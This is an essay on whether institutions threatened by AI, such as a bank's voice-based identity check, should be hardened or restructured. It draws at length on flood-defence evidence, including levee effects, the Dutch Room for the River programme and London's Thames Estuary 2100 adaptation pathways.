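# When hardening existing institutions against AI is the wrong strategy

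## Hardening, restructuring and what an institution is for

An institution is an established set of rules, roles and procedures that does a job for society. Elections, courts, banks and school exams are all examples. Many of their procedures date from a time when it was hard to imitate a stranger's voice, fake a photograph, write a competent essay on any subject or hold thousands of conversations at once. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes these things easy, so a procedure that relied on their difficulty may stop working even though nobody has changed it. Societies can respond by protecting the procedure or by replacing it with one that does not rely on that difficulty. Flood planners have long faced a similar choice, since a town by a river can raise its wall or move its houses.

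An institution's *form* is its current procedures, and its *function* is the job those procedures are meant to do. *Hardening* means adding defences so that the institution keeps its form under a new threat. *Restructuring* means changing the form so that the function no longer depends on what the threat has undermined.

A bank might let customers move money by phone once software has matched their voice to a stored recording. The voice check is the form, and the function it serves is to let only the account holder move the money. Once software can clone a voice, the bank can harden the check by adding a detector that looks for signs of cloning in each call. It can instead restructure the check by no longer treating a voice as proof of identity and asking the caller to confirm the payment on a device already linked to the account. If the bank only hardens the check, every improvement in cloning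 software is still a danger to it. Restructuring makes those improvements hardly matter, although it adds the risk that a thief steals the device.

The labels depend on where one draws the boundary. A new identity check is a minor adjustment to the bank as a whole, which keeps the same accounts, staff and regulator, but it replaces the phone line's central procedure. The labels also depend on how one states the institution's function. If the bank's job includes serving customers who own no second device, dropping the voice check without a substitute they can use is partly a withdrawal of service.

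### Changing the AI or changing society

Both of the bank's options leave the AI itself unchanged. A government could instead act on the technology, for example by requiring developers of voice-cloning software to check that the owner of a voice has agreed to the copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures capability-modifying interventions, because they affect which AI capabilities come into existence or who gets access to them. Examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests and releasing a system in stages. The paper uses *adaptation* to mean adjusting other parts of society to reduce the expected harm while the capabilities and their spread stay the same.

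They draw an analogy with climate policy, where mitigation means tackling warming at its source by reducing net carbon dioxide emissions, and adaptation means adjusting society to the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate they cite. They think work on the risks of more advanced AI systems has focused heavily on the source of the risks.

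Part of their case for redressing this is that reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took computing worth an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule for every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to ever smaller developers, and one day perhaps to private individuals. Safeguards inside models also fail, because some developers leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) they hold, and users find prompts that get round them. Restrictions also limit good uses along with bad ones. Removing knowledge of virology from a model makes it less useful to terrorists, but also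 to medical students.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, and their argument is strongest for capabilities that have already spread. In 2024, they said these included generating synthetic media. A bank worried about cloned voices can't realistically wait for every developer in every country to agree to a safeguard.

Adaptation in this sense includes both hardening and restructuring. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay on the same framework, mentions both building flood defences and changing which crops farmers grow as kinds of climate adaptation. Flood defences leave the land behind them unchanged, while changing crops slightly alters what the farm does.

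### Where a measure acts, and what it does to the institution

To find the places where adaptation can help, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps. For the bank they would run like this:

1. **Development:** a company trains a model that can clone a voice.
2. **Diffusion:** the model becomes available, whether for a fee or as a free download.
3. **Use:** a fraudster clones a customer's voice and rings the bank.
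4. **Initial harm:** the bank accepts the voice and gives the fraudster access to the account.
5. **Impact:** the customer's savings disappear.

Capability-modifying interventions come before development or diffusion, while adaptation comes before one of the last three steps. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use more difficult or less worthwhile. *Defence* lowers the chance that the use succeeds when it does occur, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds.

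Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails tailored to a particular recipient. A company can make it harder for criminals to find the names and contact details of its staff, which is avoidance. It can train staff to recognise such emails and install tools that flag them, which is defence. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are worth less to a buyer. Punishment comes after the crime but counts as avoidance, because the threat of it deters criminals beforehand.

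The scheme sorts measures by where along the path they act. What happens to the institution is a separate matter, and for the bank each of the three kinds of adaptation could go either way:

| Kind of adaptation | Keeps the voice check as it is | Changes the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Report callers with cloned voices to the police | Take large transfers off the phone line, so that a cloned voice gains little |
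| Defence | Screen every call with a clone detector | Confirm every payment on a device linked to the account |
| Remedy | Refund customers who lose money | Hold large transfers for a day, so that the customer can cancel them |

The remedies that Bernardi and colleagues list divide the same way. Against phishing, they suggest both staff training and a rule that very few employees may open the most sensitive files, and only with others' approval. Training keeps the files safe as long as everyone with access recognises the fake messages, whereas under the approval rule an attacker who deceives one employee still can't get the files. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the remedies include plans for rapid repair, which restore the old system, and decoupling, which changes how its parts depend on each other.

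Nearly all their entries on election manipulation leave the election itself unchanged. They suggest criminal penalties for interference, public awareness campaigns, records of where a piece of media came from, detection tools and impartial investigations. In extreme cases, they suggest that governments rerun the vote, which repeats the same procedure. The closest they come to restructuring is a "proof of humanity" for new social media accounts, which would change the platforms but not the ballot. They offered the lists as an aid to brainstorming and took no position on the merits of any item, so leaving open the choice between hardening and restructuring is not a flaw. But a planner could work through the whole scheme, find a measure for every step, and end up with only hardening measures.

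### Resilience, and the tension inside it

Much recent writing on AI policy uses the word *resilience* for these measures. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean a society's capacity to adapt, which they describe as its ability to repeatedly assess risks and possible responses, carry out some of those responses and measure whether they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines resilience more broadly as the ability of a society's systems to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and other damage from general-purpose AI.

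Each of the four verbs covers a group of measures. Against cyberattacks, for instance, a second login step helps an organisation resist. Dividing its network into sections helps it absorb an attack, since the infected part can shut down while the rest carries on. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Adaptation covers measures that transform systems so that later shocks do less damage. Restructuring would belong in this last group, but the examples given are mostly incentives for better security, legal liability, insurance, technical standards and incident reports. These change the pressures on institutions, and some might lead to restructuring in time, but few replace a procedure that AI has undermined.

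Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". They regard procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature and the detection of AI-generated content as still at an early stage. For most measures, they found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and their examples come from earlier risks in which AI played no part. They add that the benefits of resilience spread widely, so each company or agency has reason to spend too little on it. There is no body of trials in which either hardened or restructured institutions held up against AI.

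*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) warns that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. It also discusses the objection that talk of resilience makes a technology look inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to live with it. For example, a bank might respond to voice cloning by telling its customers to be more careful.

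The more important difficulty in choosing between hardening and restructuring is that resilience can mean keeping a system or changing it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) sets out indicators for judging how well a country could withstand AI risks. Some measure vulnerability, meaning background conditions such as poor infrastructure. Others measure coping capacity, the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, or adaptive capacity, the longer-term measures that reduce risk. The paper's review of resilience research identifies a tension between coping, which preserves the existing system's structure and identity, and adaptation and transformation, which can require people to give up the status quo.

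They do not resolve it. Their framework has no separate category for transformative capacity, the ability to reshape a system in a lasting way, so for now they count it as part of adaptive capacity. For cyber risk, the indicators they suggest are active cyber defence, AI-driven threat prediction and continuous staff training. By the definitions above, all three are hardening with newer tools. Simons and colleagues, who extend the framework from countries to companies, likewise cite a tool that finds software flaws before attackers do as an example of a transformative contribution. Such a tool may be very valuable, but it does not change the form of the institution it protects.

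Climate researchers use the word "resilient" with the same ambiguity. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, says a resilient system copes with a disturbance in ways that maintain its "essential function, identity and structure". This definition works well as long as function and structure survive or fail together. The bank can no longer keep both, so it has to choose between keeping the voice check and keeping the money safe without it.

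### Incremental and transformational adaptation

Climate researchers have two further terms for the choice. *Incremental adaptation* means doing more of what people already do to cope with a hazard, within the existing system. *Transformational adaptation* means using measures that are new to a place, adapting on a far larger scale, or changing the system or its location.

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2022* (2022) uses the example of a coastal town, where building a seawall is incremental adaptation, while changing land-use rules and moving people away from the shore in a planned way is transformational. A farmer who sows drought-tolerant crops adapts incrementally, while one who switches from crops to livestock has changed the system.

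These terms do not correspond exactly to hardening and restructuring. A transformation may change what a system is for, as when a farming region turns to mining (*A resilience glossary shaped by context*, 2023), whereas restructuring keeps the function the same. Restructuring can also be small, as at the bank, while hardening can be enormous, as with a seawall. A general call to redesign institutions for AI, such as the one in Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, is a larger and more disputed proposal than restructuring one procedure whose basis no longer holds.

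Incremental and transformational adaptation are the two ends of a range. The IPCC sees no definitive line between them and describes transformation as a complement to standard measures, though one that planners have only begun to use. A small step can also lead to a large one. For example, once lenders and insurers price climate risk into mortgages, people may gradually stop building in dangerous places. The International Institute for Environment and Development asks negotiators to treat adaptation as a flexible continuum that includes local and gradual transformations (IIED, 2025).

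Most real programmes mix the two. Street, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *The transformation-mainstreaming conundrum*, describe many that aim for fundamental change while trying to fit into existing budgets, job descriptions and planning rules. They believe programmes need both, because a plan that ignores existing structures never gets carried out and one that respects all of them may be too small for the problem. Their evidence comes from other published cases and their own work with governments, charities and businesses, mainly in Australia, Vietnam, Papua New Guinea and the UK, so "many" is an informed impression, not a count. They are more cautious than the IPCC about repeated small steps, which they think will not necessarily add up to a transformation unless somebody has planned them for that purpose.

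One of their examples is a homeowner who wants to rebuild a house to survive bushfires. The design may exist, but few builders know how to carry it out, the materials are hard to get, building standards and local regulations stand in the way, and insurers do not know how to price the lower risk. This is *lock-in*, where past investments, rules and habits make it hard to change course. It also lengthens the *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and having it working. A bank can drop its voice check largely on its own authority, but when the new form needs builders, regulators and insurers to change as well, the work has to start long before the old form fails.

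## Levees: how protection can raise the losses it is meant to prevent

A levee is a bank, usually of earth, that keeps a river off the land beside it. It is a simple case of hardening because it protects a town without changing the town itself. Engineers design each levee to hold back floods up to a certain size, and bigger floods come over the top. The usual benchmark in the United States is the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and so a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

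The *levee effect* is the tendency of flood protection to draw more people and property into danger, so that a rare failure causes greater losses. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) traces the idea to the American geographer Gilbert White, who described it in 1945. For example, a low-lying district might flood about every ten years, which keeps land cheap and buildings few. If the town builds a levee that stops these floods, the land behind it gains value and people build there. After enough dry years, many of them no longer carry flood insurance. Rules on land use may also loosen. In *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on flooding along the Mississippi, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that US officials stop managing the land behind a levee as floodplain once the levee meets federal insurance standards. When a flood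 too big for the levee eventually comes, it reaches far more buildings than the old floods did, and fewer of the owners have insurance.

Suppose a district floods once every ten years on average, and each flood does $10 million of damage. Expected losses are $1 million a year. A levee that lets through only one flood in a hundred years cuts them to $100,000. But if the property behind the levee grows tenfold, each flood that gets through does $100 million of damage, and expected losses are back at $1 million a year. Average losses end up higher than before only if property grows by a larger factor than the levee reduces the frequency of floods. But any growth makes the worst single disaster bigger, so a town can lose less on average and still be heading for a loss it can't recover from.

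Higher losses alone do not make the levee a mistake. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, and the new buildings are useful in the years they stay dry.

### The evidence for each step

Researchers have measured several of these steps separately, mostly in the United States. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2025) uses repeat sales of the same homes and finds that levees raise home values by 3–4% in the areas they protect. Values nearby fall by 1–5%, because a levee pushes some of the flood risk onto the neighbours.

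Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of levee systems from the US National Levee Database with about 70 years of annual land-cover maps. They compared urban growth behind the levees with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after each levee was built. After construction, growth sped up more behind the levees than around them. The effect was stronger in the central and western states, and in some counties growth slowed after the levee was built. Comparing each area with its county accounts for general booms, but not for the possibility that towns put levees where they already expect to expand.

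The best evidence on insurance comes from *Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023), which compares each of 195 places that gained one of 165 levees with places that gained theirs at least four years later. Its difference-in-differences design takes the change in places with a new levee and subtracts the change over the same years in places still waiting for one. Flood insurance take-up fell by a fifth, or 1.6 percentage points from a baseline of 8%. The fall followed construction, whereas premiums drop and the duty to insure ends only later, when the federal government accredits the levee. Households therefore seem to have been reacting to the levee itself.

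The abstract of a later draft, on Vinnakota's website, puts the fall at 61%, or $300 million of lost coverage. It also reports that accreditation recovered $160 million of this, because lower premiums attracted more buyers than the end of the duty to insure drove away. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, studied eight US cities and was more critical of accreditation, concluding that cancelling the duty to insure left homeowners more vulnerable. Buying less insurance is reasonable when the risk has fallen, but homeowners behind levees often misunderstand the risk that remains, according to earlier qualitative research that Vinnakota and Ziff cite.

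A line on a map might work like a levee if people assume everything outside it is safe. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 2,330 counties by measuring developed land in rings 250 metres wide around the official 100-year floodplain. In 2019, the innermost ring held 24% of all developed land in the study area. Buildings, roads and other development covered 15% of that ring, compared with 6% of the floodplain itself and 4% of the land more than 2 kilometres away.

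They conclude that the maps encourage building just past the line, where buyers escape both the insurance requirement and the stricter building rules. Their growth figures give this less support. Between 2001 and 2019, developed land grew by 17–20% at every distance outside the floodplain, but the ring nearest the line should have grown fastest if the maps were drawing building there. The maps may have had their effect before 2001, but people also like living near water, and in mountain valleys the flat land is beside the streams. Whatever the cause, buildings just past the line are in danger of flooding. When Hurricane Florence hit Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, 23% of the buildings that flooded were in the nearest ring, where the official maps showed minimal risk.

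It is harder to show that levees have raised total losses. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) argues that federal efforts to make hazardous areas safer substantially increased the potential for a catastrophe such as the one in 2005, but it explains a single disaster and has no comparison case. *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) ran a global river model with and without levees. In the model, levees greatly reduce flooding. But over four decades towns grew much faster behind levees than on unprotected land, and population growth largely cancelled the benefit, so that floods now affect about as many people in protected areas as they did in earlier decades without levees. This evidence suggests that the levee effect usually makes protection achieve much less than its builders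 hoped, but it does not show that protection usually does net harm.

### Whether building rules can stop it

People don't have to build on land just because it has become drier. Agopian, Hino and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences*, looked at 18,548 US communities and asked where new development went between 2001 and 2019. For each community they calculated

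*index = floodplain's share of new development ÷ floodplain's share of developable land*

If builders chose sites at random, the index would be 1. Nationally, floodplains had 11% of the developable land but received 7.6% of new development, which gives an index of 0.69. For housing alone, the index was 0.49. Only 26% of communities built more on their floodplains than the floodplains' share of developable land would predict. Builders still put 844,000 new homes on floodplains in under two decades.

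This fits a finding by Ding and colleagues that the levee effect in the United States has gradually reversed, which they credit to regulation and legislation. Agopian and colleagues are more careful, saying that nobody has yet established whether floodplain rules or other development trends explain the restraint. Their results on particular policies are mixed. Communities in a federal scheme that gives cheaper insurance for flood management were *more* likely to have an index above 1 (32% against 26%). They may have joined because they had already built in dangerous places, or the discount may have made such places cheaper to live in. Communities that improved their rating in the scheme did somewhat better on average than those whose rating got worse.

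The index also counts houses behind accredited levees as outside the floodplain, because accreditation removes that land from the official floodplain map. A low index therefore shows restraint on the mapped floodplain but is little evidence about land behind accredited levees, where the levee effect should be strongest. The American pattern is also not typical. *Rapid urban growth in flood zones* reports that settlements worldwide grew by 85% between 1985 and 2015, while those exposed to the highest level of flood hazard grew by 122%.

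Regulation is a plausible remedy, though I would not call it proven on this evidence. It suggests a better kind of hardening, which combines a levee with limits on what people may put behind it. For a bank, the equivalent is to keep large transfers off the phone line, however good its voice-clone detector becomes.

### When a place needs more than protection

For some places, even a well-regulated levee will not be enough. *Transformational adaptation when incremental adaptations to climate change are insufficient* (Kates, Travis and Wilbanks, 2012) tries to identify them. It first shows that large changes are unusual. Of the 314 possible climate adaptations in one official American list, all but 16 had apparently already been tried somewhere in the country.

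They class adaptation as transformational if it happens at a much larger scale, is new to a place, or changes the place or location. Their example of scale is southern Niger, where farmers let some of the shoots from old tree roots grow instead of weeding them out. So many did this that satellites now show about 5 million hectares of green belt. Crop insurance against bad weather is routine in rich countries but was new to the parts of Kenya, Malawi and Ethiopia that tried it. They think even a seawall could qualify if it were unusually large and fundamentally changed how people use the coast, but probably not if it only protected existing uses.

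Kates and colleagues argue that two conditions make such adaptation necessary. One is large vulnerability, as in the crowded deltas of Bangladesh, where even modest changes do great harm. The other is change severe enough to overwhelm otherwise robust systems. Hardening can lead to the first condition through the levee effect, because decades of successful protection can create the vulnerability that later makes a transformation necessary. Kates and colleagues drew these conditions from examples and did not test them on a sample of places that did and didn't transform.

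They also name three barriers to transforming before a disaster makes it unavoidable. The first is *uncertainty* about both the threat and the remedies, since people can put rising losses down to bad luck and truly new measures are untested. London's plan for the Thames estuary deals with this by leaving its most drastic options until after 2060. The second is *cost*, because the money is spent well before the benefits arrive. Estimates for moving Alaskan coastal villages of 250 to 600 people ranged from $20 million to $200 million per village. The third is *institutions and habits*, which keep the old system in place through property rights, disaster relief and attachment to home. Some institutions are designed to resist change. The Colorado River Compact of 1922, for example, fixed the allocation of water so that users could safely invest in dams and canals.

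### Room for the River

The Dutch traditionally dealt with river floods by building levees and then raising them. After the Rhine and Meuse flooded in 1993 and 1995, the government set up Room for the River, a programme that ran from 2006 to 2019 and gave the rivers more space. Engineers deepened channels, cleared obstructions and lowered groynes, the barriers that jut into a river from its banks. They also moved some levees inland and let the rivers flood some polders, which are areas of reclaimed land.

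The aim was still to keep towns dry, but this now depended less on the height of the levees. The approach also avoids part of the levee effect, since nobody can fill land with houses while the government reserves it for floodwater. Towns behind the relocated levees still rely on them.

The programme also aimed to improve the surroundings, for example with nature areas and recreation. Local governments could propose their own project in place of the national one if it met the same objectives. Few such proposals succeeded, but the offer helped to win local support, according to *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* (De Botselier, Groen and colleagues, 2025). The official evaluation was positive overall, and experts in five of the paper's ten interviews described the programme as a successful combination of flood safety and nature. This is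 good evidence that a country can carry out a restructuring of this size and keep public support, but it does not measure the flood damage avoided.

### Relocation that failed

Moving people away from the river has a poor record, though it ought to be the surest remedy. After the Mississippi flood of 1993, whole communities in the American Midwest relocated. Kates and colleagues report that this reduced exposure only slightly, while development elsewhere on the floodplain put more property at risk. More recently, builders in North Carolina put up ten new floodplain homes for each one the government bought out, even though the state's housing index, at 0.24, is among the better results in the country. Relocation empties particular plots, but the total amount of property at risk keeps rising unless something also prevents new building.

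In Alaska, erosion was already affecting 26 villages, and 69 more faced climate impacts that could force them to relocate. As of 2012, officials had recognised the need to relocate for more than 15 years and had been able to spend money on it for five, yet none of these villages had moved. A plan to restructure offers no protection until it is carried out, so the villages still needed defences in the meantime.

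### Lock-in on the Dutch coast

The Netherlands has made room for its rivers but has been much slower to rethink its coast. Dutch policy assumes that the sea will rise by at most 1 metre by 2100, but projections for a high-emissions future reach 1.2 metres, or more than 2 metres if Antarctic ice melts faster. De Botselier and colleagues conclude that the national flood-safety plan, the Delta Programme, does not offer enough protection after 2050 and leaves out alternatives such as moving inland or making vulnerable areas better able to cope with floods. To find out why, they studied policy documents, interviewed 13 experts and traced current choices back to their origins.

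The Dutch keep to their existing methods partly because they are very good at them. They maintain beaches and dunes by adding sand, which costs less per unit the more they use. Years of practice have made this the "go-to choice", as one interviewee put it, and untried methods look expensive and risky by comparison. The public is also proud of the dams and storm barriers built after the disastrous flood of 1953, and trusts them more than any alternative.

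Because planners assume that protection will continue, investment keeps flowing into low-lying areas. Two new nuclear power plants, for example, are planned for flood-prone Zeeland. Each investment behind a defence creates political pressure for more defence, which adds to the levee effect. It also reinforces the expectation that protection will continue.

Funding and electoral concerns also favor the present approach. The flood safety fund pays almost entirely for upgrades to meet standards that extend only to 2050, and some elected officials worry that voters will accuse them of scaremongering if they talk about more extreme sea levels. De Botselier and colleagues found no evidence that powerful companies were blocking change. Dredging firms, which profit from the present approach, were helping to develop alternatives.

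Thirteen experts on one country can't show what would have happened without the obstacles they think are holding policy back. The Dutch history does suggest that a disaster is not enough to produce restructuring, since the flood of 1953 led to bigger barriers, while the floods of 1993 and 1995 led to more room for the water.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People could easily respond to defenses against AI as they do to levees, by taking more risk. Customers who trust their bank's voice-clone detector may leave more money accessible by phone, and the bank may let its other checks lapse. Unlike floods, attacks can also become more frequent as more money is exposed, because the money attracts fraudsters. In the worked example above, growth behind the levee raised only the damage from each flood.

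A fraudster can also try a detector repeatedly until something gets through, then use the same trick on every bank that bought the same software. Engineers can estimate a 100-year flood, if imperfectly, from past river levels. Past fraud is a poor guide to what criminals will do once they have studied a new defence, so nobody can honestly give a clone detector a comparable rating.

Some of the differences between floods and fraud favour the defender. The threat of prison deters some criminals, and a bank can update its software in days, while a levee can take decades to fund and build. Repeated hardening may therefore keep up with fraud for longer than it could with a rising sea.

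## The Thames Estuary plan: protect now, rebuild when set signals arrive

A city that doesn't know how far the sea will rise can build a modest defence now and leave the larger decision until it knows more, as long as it will still have time to act. London has planned its flood defences this way since 2012.

The defences along the tidal Thames protect 1.4 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine large barriers. The best known is the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, which came into use in 1982 and officially opened in 1984. Its gates normally stay open for ships, but the Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, closes them when it forecasts a tide high enough to top the walls upstream.

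London built the Thames Barrier in response to the flood of 1953. After the flood, a government committee recommended both engineering works and care over what people built on the floodplain. According to the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the country did very well at the engineering works but less well at limiting the damage a flood would do. In another example of the levee effect, much of the building on the floodplain went ahead with little thought of flooding because people relied on the defences.

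The Agency commissioned research for the plan from the Met Office and others, who estimated a likely sea level rise of 20 to 90 centimetres over the century, with 2 metres as a highly unlikely extreme. Storm surges come on top of that. The Agency tested its options against a worst case in which the highest water levels rise by 2.7 metres. This was lower than its earlier worst case of 4.2 metres, so for this century it dropped the most drastic option, a dam that would keep out every tide.

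The Environment Agency decided against building for the worst case straight away because the works would be expensive, would damage the estuary and might turn out to be a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly. Instead it divided the century into three stages. Until 2034 it would maintain the defences and make small improvements, for about £1.5 billion. From 2035 to 2049 it would raise or replace many of the walls, for £1.8 billion. A major change to the whole system, costing £6–7 billion, would then have to be working by 2070.

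The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for that major change, all of them engineering works that would leave existing homes and businesses where they are. Most involve improving the present barrier or building a new one further downstream, with or without locks. One would let the highest tides spill onto four marshes, much as the Dutch let rivers flood some polders. In the outer marshes, where there is little property, the Agency will keep most walls at their present height and accept more floods. Elsewhere the plan is mostly hardening in stages, so it is more useful as a model of how to time a big change than as an example of restructuring.

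### How adaptation pathways work

Planners call the method *adaptation pathways*. The version that water managers use most, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, comes from a 2013 paper by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. Planners first find each measure's tipping point, the condition under which it stops doing its job. They can state this in centimetres of sea-level rise without guessing the year. Next they work out which measures could take over at that point, and draw the possible sequences as a route map. They compare the costs and benefits of the routes, choose one for the most likely rate of change, and pick indicators to monitor. If the sea rises faster than they assumed, they bring the next measure forward or switch to another route.

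One tipping point on the Thames is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, beyond which crews would not have enough time to maintain the gates. As the sea rises, more tides require a closure. Raising the walls upstream by about 50 centimetres lets the gates stay open during higher tides, and the Agency expects to do this once by 2050 and again by 2090. A third round would change the riverside too much, so by 2120 the Agency expects to need a second set of gates, for reliability, and locks that let ships pass while the gates are shut. It could add these to the present barrier or to a new one, so its choice in 2040 will not rule them out.

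A *trigger* is a measurable signal, agreed in advance, at which a plan moves to its next stage. It has to come before the tipping point by at least the lead time of the next measure. If the sea rises steadily, then

*trigger level = level at which the measure fails − (rise per year × lead time in years)*

Suppose a town's sea wall will fail once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during the work, so the town has to start when the rise reaches 35 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, it has to start at 20 centimetres. Above about 17 millimetres a year, it has to start before the sea begins to rise. Planners can likewise be too late from the outset when a threat develops as fast as AI does.

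The Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, surge height, the condition of the walls, the number of closures, the value of what people have built on the floodplain and public attitudes to flood risk. A large change in any of them can prompt an early review of the plan.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a town can build a wall for 10 that will hold for ten years, or rebuild its waterfront for 100, now or in ten years, so that high water no longer does harm. There is a 30% chance that sea-level rise will be severe, in which case the town loses 400 in year ten unless it has rebuilt. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a cost of 100 in ten years counts as 74 today.

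| Strategy | Calculation | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild now | 100 | 100 |
| Build the wall, then rebuild only if a timely signal shows the need | 10 + 0.3 × 74.4 | 32 |
| Build the wall, but the signal comes too late to rebuild | 10 + 0.3 × 297.6 | 99 |

Waiting saves 68 if the signal comes in time and almost nothing if it doesn't. Most of the 68 comes from the 70% chance that the town never has to rebuild. Paying later saves little by itself, since building the wall and then rebuilding in ten years regardless would still cost 84.

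Even if the signal comes in time only half the times the town needs it, waiting has an expected cost of 66, which is still less than rebuilding now. But the case for waiting weakens as severe change becomes more likely. At a 60% chance, a late signal brings the expected cost to 189, and waiting is worthwhile only if the signal comes in time at least about two times out of three.

A false alarm makes the town spend 100 on a rebuild it didn't need, while a missed signal costs it 300 more than the rebuild would have. At these costs, the town should set its trigger early and accept that it will sometimes rebuild unnecessarily.

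Real planners don't have an agreed figure like 30%, partly because experts disagree about how fast the Antarctic ice could melt. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects that sea levels around Britain will rise 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", where ice sheets become unstable, they rise more than 15 metres by 2300.

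### Which deadlines have moved

The Environment Agency completed its first full update of the plan in 2023. The dates below come from its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the option for the end of the century | 2050 | 2040 |
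| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) recorded that the sea had risen about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected. The barrier's closures then gave planners a more exact reason to move the upstream deadline. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many possible futures, with different tides, surges, river flows and forecasting errors, and counts the closures in each. In these simulations, the average number of closures reached the limit of 50 sooner than the Agency had expected, partly because tides peak in cycles that last several years.

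The Agency also found that it had underestimated how long the downstream works would take to plan, and it now allows 10 to 15 years instead of five. The deadline for the works stayed at 2040, so even without any change in sea level, the start of planning moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than expected. According to The Greenwich Wire's (2026) account of that report, a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. Publicly, the Agency said only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

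If the officials are right about both the date and the construction time, London should choose its new barrier between 2020 and 2030, but the plan allows until 2040. The same report projects that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls that are supposed to reduce closures. Those walls may also be late. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes mentions doubts inside the Agency about whether it can get enough landowners to take part. In 2012, the estuary's walls and embankments had more than 3,000 owners.

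The plan's record so far is mixed. In 2023, regular reviews caught a problem that a fixed plan might have missed, with 27 years to spare. But the plan's largest decision may already be urgent, and the Agency's published timetable does not yet reflect that.

### Signals that are early and reliable

Bloemen and colleagues worked on the Thames plan and the Dutch Delta Programme, two of the world's largest uses of pathways in flood management. They found that pathways helped get long-term plans approved and persuaded politicians to keep later options open. In a 2013 survey at a Dutch water congress, 72% of the 645 respondents thought the Delta Programme had succeeded in linking short-term decisions to long-term aims, but only 47% approved of using pathways to allow later switches. This evidence is about planning and comes mostly from people involved in it. An official Dutch evaluation in 2016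 concluded that it was too early to judge how much adaptability helped once building began.

The practitioners had trouble finding good signals. Sea level suits the method because it follows a fairly steady trend. But peak river flows vary so much from year to year that detecting the effect of climate change could take three or four decades, even if the change were rapid. By then, the time needed to plan and build a new barrier might already have passed.

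The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, which accounted for more than a fifth of its closures in its first 40 years. According to Carbon Brief, the Agency treats the limit of 50 closures as an average over time, so one such winter does not count as reaching it. Averaging avoids a false alarm, but it takes years to show that something has changed.

Planners could gain time by monitoring the causes of sea-level rise. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025) draw on a workshop of 22 scientists and policymakers in the Netherlands. They point out that a sudden acceleration only shows up in sea-level records once it exceeds the normal uncertainty of the projections. Changes in ice sheets or ocean currents might give an earlier warning. Using these signals is still a proposal, and the researchers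 recommend studying whether they would be informative enough to act on and how governments would respond to them.

Dutch planners had to suspend work on triggers for the freshwater supply because their policy aims were too vague for anyone to tell when a measure had stopped meeting them. A crude rule can also work better than a flexible one. Bloemen and colleagues cite research on British flood planning which found that a flat 20% allowance for higher river flows changed local plans more effectively than flexible guidance on sea level, even though experts considered the allowance makeshift. The flexible guidance left officials anxious about whether and how to act.

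### Whether waiting makes the change harder

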